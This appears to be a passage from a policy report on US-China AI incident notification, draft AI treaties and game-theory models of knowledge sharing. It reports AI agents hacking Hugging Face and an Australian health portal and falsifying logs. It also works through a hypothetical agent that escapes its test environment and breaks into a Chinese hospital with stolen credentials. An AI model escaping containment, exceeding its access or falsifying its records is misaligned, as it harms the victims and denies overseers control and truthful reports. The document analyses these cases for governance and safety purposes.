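The convention covers reprocessing plants, so Russia's best legal defence would have been that the release fell below the threshold for notification. The concentrations that reached the rest of Europe were far too low to harm anyone, but this became clear only after other countries had measured them. The duty to notify also applies to releases that may turn out to matter abroad, and on the day of a large release nobody can be sure where the wind will carry it. Russia instead denied the accident altogether, and the convention gave other states no means of disproving the denial.

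The accident at the Nyonoksa naval test range on the White Sea, where something exploded on 8 August 2019, raised the question of military devices. The Russian defence ministry announced the explosion the same day but denied any dangerous release, while officials in nearby Severodvinsk reported a brief rise in radiation. Rosatom later said that five of its employees had died while working on an isotope power source for a rocket engine. American officials believed the device was a nuclear-powered cruise missile. The international network that detects nuclear tests recorded the blast, and several of its stations in Russia stopped sending data within days. Norway found a trace of radioactive iodine near its border with Russia but could not establish its source.

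Outsiders therefore detected the explosion, but not necessarily a release from it. Whether the convention applied depended on the type of device. It covers any reactor "wherever located", but mentions isotope power sources only for objects in space. The Russian weather service later identified short-lived isotopes that pointed to a reactor, yet for weeks the only official description came from the organisation that had built the device. Russia could also argue that no other country was in danger.

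In both cases, the state that had the accident, or probably had it, also judged whether it had to report it. Foreign instruments showed that something had happened, but not why. An AI accident may be even harder to detect from outside, because a program that enters a foreign computer network leaves nothing in the air for instruments to measure.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both published accounts of the meeting but announced no concrete cooperation, according to Geopolitechs' commentary *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, which treats the meeting as preparation for later talks. More than two years passed without another round. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, finds this gap remarkable given the growing number of AI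 incidents (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to resume government talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

The next step came out of trade consultations that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September. The proposals included a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, The Straits Times reported. According to China's commerce ministry, they set up the AI dialogue within the existing mechanism for trade talks and held its first session during the consultations (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). Bessent suggested that later talks could cover protocols for AI agents that nobody can control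 and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

The White House announced the agreement on 25 September and the Chinese government published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two versions agree on the substance, which is a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text sets the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese text "in November 2026". The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, while the Chinese text uses the ordinary term.

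The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry replied only that it "respects the US side's wording". The choice of term is mostly a matter of Trump's taste, but it could cause trouble in a binding text. Many specialists use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and a channel limited to those systems would have nothing to cover today.

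More importantly, in both versions the governments agreed to set up a channel, but neither promised to send anything through it. The summit also produced an agreement to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)).

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and that the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstanding between the two systems. He also expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these practices would differ from sending an alert about a single event because the recipient could reuse them.

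On 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations could rent in foreign data centres. China threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and in its official account China promised more cooperation on AI but announced no breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

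The governments then gave different accounts of what the leaders had agreed about military AI. In an interview the next day, Bessent said that they wanted humans to be involved in "any military decisions" and did not want AI to act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). These are different limits, since an army makes many decisions that are not major actions. In the Chinese version, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) takes from Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither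 government has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding.

Trump went further on 20 November, telling reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details of their content or timing (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). In September he had wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said China did too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). His change of tone matters for the channel's prospects, but it is unclear whether the channel was working by 20 November.

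Chinese experts discussed incident reports again at a forum in Hong Kong around the beginning of December. Several of them opposed recent calls by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development. One of them, Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports (DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*). His position suggests that China could accept a duty to report incidents even if it rejects a slowdown.

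### What the channel leaves undefined

The 1986 convention defines a nuclear accident, but neither the US nor China has said what counts as an AI incident. The investor Stephen Wu pointed out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that it could be a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a financial market crash.

Specialists who spoke to VOA expect different triggers. Paul Triolo, the consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely one is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese platform, the July break-in would have met Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. It is hard to say whether it would have counted as a threat to national security, the standard in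 the September proposal, because governments interpret that phrase as they please.

If a state has to report only serious harm, its warning may help explain the damage but will come too late to prevent it, for example after a hospital's computers have failed. If it has to report every unauthorised login, the people on duty will soon stop reading the messages. Negotiators could borrow from the 1986 convention, which covers accidents at listed facilities that have an effect abroad. They might list hospitals, power grids, banks and military networks, and require a notice whenever an agent gets into one of them, even if it has done no damage. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks with AI. A government would never report its own attacks, but it could still warn a rival about a criminal group.

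It is also uncertain who would operate the channel. The treasury secretary leads the dialogue for the United States. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither country has an institution that can test models and also has authority over national security and access to the top leadership. Senior officials could calm a crisis but might misread the technical evidence, and engineers who could quickly understand it might not be able to reach a minister at night. Sisson thinks that news of an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both leaders, so a workable channel would need a technical desk for ordinary cases and a fixed route from that desk to the leaders.

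Making the dialogue part of the trade talks also weakens it. A quarrel over tariffs or chips could suspend the talks in which officials are supposed to agree on rules for emergencies, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). One advantage is that Bessent and He Lifeng know each other and can get decisions made.

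No deadline has appeared in public either. "Forthwith" may be enough for a reactor accident, which the operator usually notices within minutes. An AI developer may need days to notice that one of its agents has escaped, and its government can pass on only what the developer reports. A 2025 California law gave AI developers fifteen days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people were in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An American warning that depended on the longer deadline would reach Beijing about two weeks late.

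Finally, the two governments have not explained how they would protect what they tell each other. Triolo believes that how long the channel lasts will depend on this. Besides keeping a report secret from third parties, the recipient might have to promise not to use it against the company that caused the incident. A company that expects a foreign prosecutor to read its first, confused account will let its lawyers rewrite it, which delays the report. Civil aviation partly solves this problem by keeping accident investigators separate from the authorities that assign blame.

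### How late disclosure comes

A developer can take days to discover its own part in an incident, as the attack on Hugging Face shows. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July, according to the company's technical report of August 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI did not determine that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. It published its full report on 26 August, alongside reports by two outside research groups.

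The victim therefore went public four days before OpenAI made the connection. OpenAI could not have told the US government where the attack came from until it knew itself, so no treaty could have produced a useful official warning during the attack. With a deadline of 24 hours from discovery, a notice would have gone out on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended. That would still have helped a foreign victim understand the attack, but not stop it. A deadline would achieve little unless developers also monitored their agents well enough to discover such attacks sooner.

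The Hugging Face case was also easy in some respects. Both companies were based in the United States, they shared a language and legal system, and neither had reason to suspect the other of working for a hostile government.

VOA reports that Australia attributed the breach of a government portal for health data to an OpenAI agent. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal. Neither VOA nor The Straits Times dates the breach or the first warning to Australia, so the case is weaker evidence about delay. But it shows that an agent can reach a foreign government's health systems, apparently without anyone intending it. Australia, a close US ally, had good reason to believe the breach was an accident, but China would not start from that assumption.

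### An American agent in a Chinese hospital

Suppose an American company is testing an agent on difficult computer tasks. The agent escapes the test environment, rents a server in a third country and uses a stolen password to enter a Chinese hospital's network. The table gives one plausible course of events.

| Time | The American company | The US government | The hospital and the Chinese government |
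|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1: the agent gets in | Has records of the agent's actions, but nobody has read them | Knows nothing | See an unfamiliar login at most |
| Day 2: the appointment system fails | Knows nothing | Knows nothing | Know of an intrusion through a foreign server, but not who is behind it |
| Day 3: the company's monitoring raises an alarm | Knows the model, its task and the addresses it used, but not what they belong to | Knows nothing until the company reports | Trace the server's rental to an American account |
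| Day 4: the company reports | Has stopped the agent, as far as it can tell | Has the company's account and can ask its own agencies whether they were involved | Know the damage, and suspect an American attack |

The most dangerous moment is the third day, when Chinese officials have evidence that points to the United States and the people who could explain it have not yet spoken to their own government. A researcher at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) warns that states could easily misread such an incident as intentional escalation. Christopher LaRoche made the same point about the OpenAI hacks in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 15 November, writing that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

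Washington's notice should begin with what the hospital needs to shut the agent out: the addresses it used, the accounts it took over, any programs it installed and whether the company has stopped it. It should list the files the agent changed, because doctors have to know whether the dosages and blood groups in their records are still correct. It should also give the cause as far as the company understands it, including the task the company had set the agent. The 1986 convention calls for a weather forecast so that neighbours can prepare. The equivalent here is an estimate of which other networks the agent may have entered, and only someone who has studied the company's records can make that estimate.

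A bare denial would not persuade Beijing, since a government that had ordered the attack would also deny it. The technical details are better evidence. Chinese engineers can compare the addresses and times with the hospital's own records, and they can lock the intruder out by changing the passwords on the list. An attacker who wanted to stay in the network would not help them do that. This is not proof of innocence, because a clever attacker might give up one way in to protect another. The notice should therefore also name an engineer who can answer questions, and state that no American agency directed the agent. Whoever signs that statement must first check with the intelligence services, because if it proved false, Beijing would not believe the next one.

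The notice can leave out the model's weights, its training method and the design of the test, because China does not need them to protect the hospital. The notice is harder to write if the agent discovered and exploited a flaw in widely used software. The hospital has to repair the flaw, but information about it would also allow Chinese hackers to break into American systems that still have it. Washington could first ask the software's maker for a repair and send that to China, which would cause some delay, or it could tell the hospital how to block the agent without explaining the flaw.

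The first notice will also contain mistakes. OpenAI's agents falsified logs in July, so a company may sincerely report that its agent accessed three machines when it accessed thirty. As under the 1986 convention, the sender should be free to correct its account later. It should also mark from the start which statements it has confirmed, so that the other state doesn't mistake an honest correction for evidence that the first notice was a lie.

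The reverse case would be harder to handle. Anyone can build an agent on a Chinese open-weight model and run it on a private computer. If such an agent entered an American hospital's computer systems, the Chinese developer would have no records of its actions and could not stop it. China might learn of the incident only from the United States. The duty to give notice would have to fall on the state where somebody runs the agent, and often nobody would know at first which state that was.

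### Would anyone answer?

The record of earlier US-China hotlines supports the sceptics. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis and used it dozens of times, according to War on the Rocks, an online magazine about security. Washington and Beijing announced a similar telephone link in April 1998. But Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recounts that Chinese officials did not answer it after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American and a Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. China also did not use a separate link between the defence ministries during disputes in 2022 and 2023. A call on that link requires 48 hours' notice.

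The Belgrade case closely resembles the hospital example. The United States had done the damage, said it was an accident and wanted to explain, but China was too angry or too suspicious to take the call. A better phone line would not have changed that. A written notice might work better because the recipient doesn't have to agree to talk. Engineers in Beijing could use a list of addresses to protect the hospital even while their leaders refused to speak to Washington. The 1986 convention also lets a state send its notice through the IAEA, so governments that are not speaking can still exchange facts, but there is no such agency for AI.

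Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings with a narrow agenda, so that the specialists know each other before a crisis. Their model is the talks on safety at sea that the two countries' armed forces have held since 1998. Those talks have lasted, but China cancelled them too in 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and resumed them only in 2024. Regular meetings evidently make contact more robust but do not protect it from a serious political quarrel.

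Another objection is that the United States would help a competitor. Trump does not want to share the American lead, and Bessent argued after Shenzhen that this lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. At a Council on Foreign Relations panel reported by VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes any talks on cooperation harder. He thought the modest results of September might already be near the limit of what the relationship allows, though he saw value in talks that help each government understand the risks.

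The objection is fairly easy to answer for incident notices, because nobody could learn how to train a better model from a list of addresses and stolen passwords. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* argues that the two countries can cooperate on the safety of military AI without sharing model weights, source code or classified data. Chan even thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve such talks, though Chan considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely.

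The answer is less convincing for the exchange on testing that Bessent announced. The allied institutes already publish their general methods, so China would gain most from what they hold back, such as the questions in a test for weapons knowledge or the result that makes a developer delay a release. Washington has most reason to keep those details secret. A single incident report reveals little about a company's methods, but a government that received every report for several years would also learn what American agents can do, how their developers monitor them and which defences fail most often. The United States would learn the same about China if Chinese companies had as many incidents and reported them as honestly.

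## What draft AI treaties would oblige states to share

The United States and China have published almost no rules for their incident channel, but researchers outside government have been drafting detailed AI agreements since 2023. One draft would halt work on the most powerful systems and open smaller training runs to American and Chinese inspectors. Another would let developers continue as long as public testers were satisfied. A third would certify whole countries and restrict trade with those that lack certification. The drafts are mainly meant to stop dangerous development, so most of the information states would have to disclose is for checking their compliance.

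### Training code for Washington and Beijing

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for warning that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Their agreement defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can predict which training run would produce such a system, so they limit the number of arithmetic operations in each run. The agreement would ban any run above 10^24 operations, and DeepSeek's R1 took about four times that many. Runs below 10^22 would need no permission. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly a week to perform 10^22 operations.

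A state would have to report every training run between the two limits, including those of private companies, to a Coalition Technical Body before the run started. The report would include all the training code and data and an estimate of the operations needed. The body's staff could examine the data only under supervision, with a log of each access and safeguards against copying. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing, and they could not take data or storage devices away. During training, the technical body could ask for copies of the model and order a pause if it showed worrying abilities.

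The rules on secrecy are hard to reconcile. One article requires the technical body to protect commercial and state secrets, but also to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. Read literally, this would let China see an American company's training code. The model itself would be safer, because no state could access a model it had not trained without the owner's consent. Such training runs could use only techniques on an approved list, so their code would reveal less than the methods used to train a frontier model, but how a company combines approved techniques can also be valuable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead.

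Other members would learn much less than the United States and China, which would receive test results automatically. After testing a declared model, the technical body could give the other members a summary of the results, but it would not have to. Its director could release details to members or the public if that seemed necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

States would also have to list their large groups of AI chips within 120 days, with locations and serial numbers, and update the list at least every 90 days. The agreement relies on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to catch what governments leave out. Members would have to offer whistleblowers asylum, and a confidentiality contract could not stop an employee from reporting a hidden training run.

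### What happens when a state refuses

A state that withheld training data could lose permission for the run. If another member suspected a violation, the state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If inspectors were then sent, the state would have to admit them within 24 hours. The coalition's executive council could then call for sanctions or make the state give up AI hardware. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence of work towards superintelligence could sabotage the project with a cyberattack or destroy the hardware by military force. A state could leave the agreement with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

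These penalties would affect small states more. The United States and China would at first be the only members of the executive council, which must approve inspections of suspected sites by consensus, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The other could then rely only on its own intelligence, its inspectors at declared sites and the threat of force, which is not very credible between nuclear powers.

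An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, distributes power differently. It accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose argument the later agreement adopts. The draft treaty's council would have fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and could approve an inspection by majority vote. The new international agency would keep declared training runs secret from all members unless it found a violation, in which case it would give them enough information to judge for themselves. If the agency did not respond to a reported run within 30 days, the developer could go ahead.

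Under the earlier draft, the United States and China would have to trust an agency that neither controlled. The November text removes that requirement, but the two countries would have to show each other their code. Scher and colleagues believe that both countries would insist on verification based on their own analysis. They are probably right, but the change also removes the secrecy that would have made the agreement easier for companies to accept.

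### Letting development continue under inspection

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025, would require developers above a threshold of computing power to submit to audits, but would not ban large training runs outright. Government AI safety institutes would set the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues do not propose a figure, but the thresholds in the earlier proposals they reviewed ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 operations.

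The institutes, or other public bodies, would examine a model at intervals during its development. They would need more than the answers an ordinary user sees. Full access can include the model's weights, its internal calculations and permission to train it further. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management, and cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers used. Ideally, the treaty would cover both military and civilian models.

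A developer who refused the institute access would probably have to pause development, because the state must ensure a pause unless the institute is convinced that the risk is acceptable. The proposal sets no comparable consequence for a state that ignores its own institute's findings. It leaves enforcement to each state and provides for inspections, possibly by an international body.

The treaty's largest gap is that it does not oblige an institute to pass its results to a foreign one, although it does describe what developers disclose to auditors. Scholefield and colleagues explain in their review that security rules may allow an institute to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. Other institutes would then have to accept its conclusions. For example, an American company's weights would stay in the United States, and the Chinese government would have to take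 an American official's word that the model was safe. The British institute has stated that evaluations cannot yet certify that a system is safe, so even an honest official could be wrong.

Scholefield and colleagues also want companies to report incidents of harm, but as preparation for a treaty. They hope the reports will make the public and politicians take the risks seriously enough to support one.

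### Certifying countries instead of models

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than companies or individual AI projects, for meeting agreed standards of oversight. Each country would regulate its own developers, for instance by licensing those that train models above 10^24 operations, and cloud companies could refuse to serve developers without a licence. The organisation would have to learn how well each country's rules work, which requires far less technical disclosure than inspecting training code.

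Certified countries could ban imports from a country that failed or refused certification if AI was used anywhere in the goods' supply chain. Trager and colleagues suggest that a country might have to apply both the import and export standards to be certified. Scholefield and colleagues find this kind of pressure promising, citing research that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include means of enforcement. Such bans would work best on a small country that depends on exports. If China stayed outside, banning all Chinese goods made with AI would be very expensive for the countries imposing the ban.

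The scheme covers only civilian AI, so military laboratories would not have to report anything. This exemption makes the scheme easier to negotiate, but a government could avoid reporting a dangerous project by moving it into a military programme.

A related proposal, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), would create an international body to set standards and help countries that lack the means to meet them. The body could also monitor compliance, as existing bodies do in aviation and shipping. Its help would teach countries how to supervise AI, which is safer than teaching them how to build it.

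### Which knowledge the drafts cover

The table shows what states would have to share under each draft.

| Kind of knowledge | Earlier MIRI draft | MIRI agreement, November 2025 | Conditional treaty | Civilian certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | **Gap:** voluntary funding only | **Gap:** no duty to share | **Gap:** no duty to share | **Gap:** certification does not depend on it |
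| Risk knowledge | Evidence of violations goes to all members; test summaries are optional | All findings go to the United States and China; summaries for others are optional | Auditors learn of risks; **gap:** no duty to tell other states | Evidence on a country's rules and enforcement |
| Development knowledge | Training code goes to the agency, which keeps it secret | Training code and data go to the technical body, whose information the United States and China receive | Auditors examine models | **Gap:** certification does not depend on it |
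| Safety technology | Joint work on monitoring chips; otherwise a **gap** | Joint work on monitoring chips; otherwise a **gap** | **Gap:** no duty to share | **Gap:** certification does not depend on it |

When a draft treaty leaves out development knowledge, the omission is usually deliberate, because the drafters want fewer people to know how to build dangerous systems. It is harder to see why a safety treaty should leave out safety research and technology. A treaty could at least have covered unpublished results, such as which safety methods failed. It could also have required states to share misuse filters or ways of protecting model weights.

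Neither the November agreement nor the conditional treaty contains a duty like the 1986 convention's to warn other states of an accident. If an escaped AI agent were found in a foreign hospital's systems, the government responsible would have to send a notice only if the case also involved a breach of the rules on training or chips. MIRI's researchers recommend hotlines between American and Chinese officials only as a preparatory step.

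They also describe stages that could lead to their agreement. In the second, the United States and China would confidentially tell each other once a year what their most consequential AI systems can do and where their data centres are, but would not share model weights or algorithms. Each would also give advance notice of major training runs. These disclosures would go well beyond the incident channel the two governments have announced, but a rival would learn much less about building AI from them than from the training code shared under the final agreement.

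### Restricting dangerous research

The MIRI agreement restricts research as well as computing power because better methods would soon make the limits on computing power useless. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years, and a developer could train it without telling anyone. A single discovery can speed this up. According to the same research, the transformer alone reduced the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to around two years of progress.

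The agreement therefore restricts training methods that would significantly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the computing power it needs. It also restricts methods for training across many small sites that inspectors would miss, better AI chips, and better ways to make those chips. Research on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis, remains unrestricted as long as it does not advance general abilities.

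A Research Controls division within the technical body would sort restricted research into two classes. Scientists could continue "controlled" research, but their governments would have to monitor it and let the division review it. "Prohibited" research would have to stop, and nobody could fund, teach or publish it. If a scientist made a restricted discovery by accident, a national agency would contain the information and report it to the division.

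Each member would send a representative to this division, but the United States and China would have the final say. In an emergency, the technical body's director could immediately change which research is restricted. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto it.

The agreement also depends on progress in safety research. Scher and colleagues suggest that states might lift the restrictions once researchers had been successfully solving problems in alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) for several years. Yet no article obliges members to pay for this research or share its results. The earlier draft let states contribute voluntarily to safety research and the exchange of information. The November text drops that clause and mentions international support for safety research only in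 its appendices.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made chatbots both less harmful and more useful, which shows how difficult it could be to sort methods into prohibited, permitted and controlled classes. Prohibiting RLHF when it was new would have deprived the world of a safety method, but permitting it would have helped every developer build a more capable product. If a reviewer had put it in the controlled class, they would still have had to decide who could learn the details.

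### Objections to the research ban

The most practical objection is that the ban would also discourage safety research. Governments would have to impose penalties severe enough to deter violations, so cautious scientists would avoid any work close to what is banned. Runs above 10^22 operations could use only approved techniques, so a team with a new training method that reduced deception would need permission before testing it in a run that large.

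Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but consider them necessary here. They want to keep the restrictions narrow, let scientists ask the division for rulings and allow exemptions for activities such as safety evaluations. These measures protect people who test existing models better than those who develop new training methods. A ruling helps only if it comes quickly, but the agreement sets no deadline.

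The earlier draft restricted any improvement in the abilities or efficiency of frontier models, as well as all AI research outside machine learning. The November text permits more research, but its wording creates some hard cases because someone must decide what counts as a "significant" increase in ability. American and Chinese officials could disagree about that in good faith, or each could try to restrict the field where the other was ahead.

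Some researchers hope to automate safety research using capable AI systems that the agreement would prevent anyone from building. Scher and colleagues answer that such systems might be unable to solve alignment quickly, and that people might not be able to trust or control them. More capable systems would have a better chance of succeeding but would also be more dangerous to build. This is a reasonable argument against relying on automation, but a long halt could still slow safety research.

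The ban could also fail to keep knowledge secret. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite the American secrecy law of 1946, which made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even in a private company. The law did not preserve the American nuclear monopoly, and American courts have never settled whether this rule violates freedom of speech. The government sued *The Progressive* in 1979 over its plan to reveal how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that precedents show only that a measure is possible, not that it will work.

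Scher and colleagues hope the small number of experts will make enforcement easier. They estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only a few hundred are critical to frontier development. The coalition could interview these people, track their employment and place auditors in their organisations. But Scher and colleagues concede that a handful of researchers with ordinary computers might explore a different approach to AI without anyone noticing, which watching the leading companies would do little to prevent.

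The reviewing body would become a danger because it would collect reports of restricted discoveries from every member, and the United States and China would receive all of them. If the agreement later collapsed, the two countries best able to use the most efficient training methods would know what other countries had found. A state that leaves has to give up its chips, but its officials would still know what was in the reports they had read.

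Scher and colleagues respond to fears about abuse of power by arguing that superintelligence could give far more power to the few people who controlled it. They suggest joint controls, narrow powers and transparency as safeguards. These could help protect scientists from their own governments, but they do not address what the United States and China would learn from the reports. The drafters could reduce that danger by showing the technical details to only a few specialists and telling the governments only that a discovery existed and who had contained it. They would then have to give up the rule that the technical body withholds nothing from either country.

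### Producing knowledge in common

Other drafters would have states produce knowledge together in a joint laboratory instead of handing it over. Scholefield and colleagues review several proposals that combine such a laboratory with a ban on equally large projects elsewhere. Tolga Bilge's treaty would limit even its Joint AI Safety Laboratory to 2.5 × 10^25 operations per model. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would reserve models above 10^24 operations for a Multinational AGI Consortium. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that roughly matches the full range of human abilities. Duncan Cass-Beggs and co-authors would assign projects whose risk exceeds what they call a tolerable level to a joint laboratory. They would prohibit projects with an unacceptable risk until adequate safety and control measures existed.

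Such a laboratory could pool scarce talent and let specialists pass on tacit knowledge by working together. Wasil and co-authors add that interesting research might attract experts to an institution that also has to enforce the rules. Scientists tempted by a company's salary might find research more appealing than a career of inspections.

But the conflict between sharing and secrecy would remain even with the laboratory. If American and Chinese scientists built the world's most capable model together, both groups would know how to build another. Their governments could restrict the documents they took home, but not what they had learned. Knowledge from shared projects can also leak to non-member states, as European centrifuge designs leaked to Pakistan. The danger would be smaller if the laboratory studied only the safety of existing models, but states would then have less reason to join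 because it would not share new capabilities.

Drafters disagree about whether a joint international laboratory deserves special rights. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt an international research institute from their audits, and they consider trade and benefit sharing more promising incentives than joint research. Scher and colleagues reject a joint development project as an alternative to a halt because international scientists do not know how to align superintelligence either. But they list a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for eventually lifting the restrictions. Under their plan, states would share the most dangerous development knowledge last, after years of safety research that the agreement does not oblige anyone to share.

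## When sharing pays: models of leaders and followers

No court can force a great power to keep a promise to share knowledge, so an agreement between rivals would last only as long as each gained more by keeping it than by breaking it. To study when this is the case, game theorists write down what each player can do and what it gains, then look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only its own.

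The most pessimistic models have a single round. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's multiplied by the intensity of the rivalry. A country that slows down to improve safety falls behind if the other does not slow down too, so both neglect safety. Sharing a discovery would make no sense either, because it strengthens the rival and brings nothing in return. But governments deal with each other repeatedly, so one can make its behaviour next year depend on what the other does this year.

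### A deal that enforces itself

Stafford and Trager use this possibility in a model of two states, a leader and a follower, over an unlimited number of periods. Knowledge of AI comes in steps, like the rungs of a ladder, and the leader starts at least one step ahead. At some step that nobody knows in advance, a state reaches "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. Every period has the same order of moves:

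1. Each state decides whether to do research, which has a fixed cost.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery, which takes it up one step. It may also cause an accident, which harms both states equally.
3. Both states learn whether anyone has reached transformative AI.
4. If nobody has, the state that is ahead decides how much of its extra knowledge to share.

Each step of knowledge brings a benefit in every later period. The two states split this benefit if both have the knowledge; otherwise the leader keeps all of it. The first state to reach transformative AI gains an extra benefit in every later period, while the other state suffers a loss.

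Under the deal, the follower stops doing research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one step of older knowledge, so the gap between the two stays the same. The leader keeps only the final discovery, the one that brings transformative AI. If the leader fails to share, or the follower does any research, both return to racing permanently, a threat game theorists call a grim trigger.

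The leader gives up half the benefit of every step it shares. In return, it is certain to win and avoids the accidents that the follower's research would have caused. It will share if these gains outweigh the loss. The follower loses its chance of winning but gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Stafford and Trager assume that this knowledge carries no risk of accidents because the leader has already tested it.

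### A numerical illustration

Stafford and Trager give an example in which one period of research costs 1. Each step of knowledge is worth 0.9 per period to a state that holds it alone, and 0.45 to each state if both hold it. If the leader has five steps and the follower three, the follower earns 1.35 per period from its knowledge (3 × 0.45) and the leader 3.15 (3 × 0.45 + 2 × 0.9). A state that does research has a 40 per cent chance of a discovery, and each discovery at the frontier has a 10 per cent chance of being transformative AI. The winner then gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. Accidents from each state's research reduce both states' payoffs by an average of 0.25 per period, and both states value next period's gains at 95 per cent of this period's. The numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for real countries.

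If both states raced, the follower would win about 35 per cent of the time from one step behind, 24 per cent from two steps and 17 per cent from three. The table shows what each state can expect in total under the model's rules, leaving out the benefit of knowledge it already had. The figures for the leader apply when it has just made a discovery and must decide whether to share it.

| Gap in steps | Follower keeps the deal | Follower races | Leader shares | Leader withholds and races | Result |
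|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 43.9 | 40.8 | The follower breaks the deal |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 43.9 | 43.1 | The deal holds |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 43.9 | 44.4 | The leader breaks the deal |

A follower two steps behind gets a negative payoff from the deal, because the leader will eventually reach transformative AI, but racing would be worse. With a gap of one step, the follower's chance of winning is high enough that it prefers to race. With a gap of three, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Even at two steps, the leader gains only 0.8 by sharing, so a slightly different estimate of the costs could remove its reason to share.

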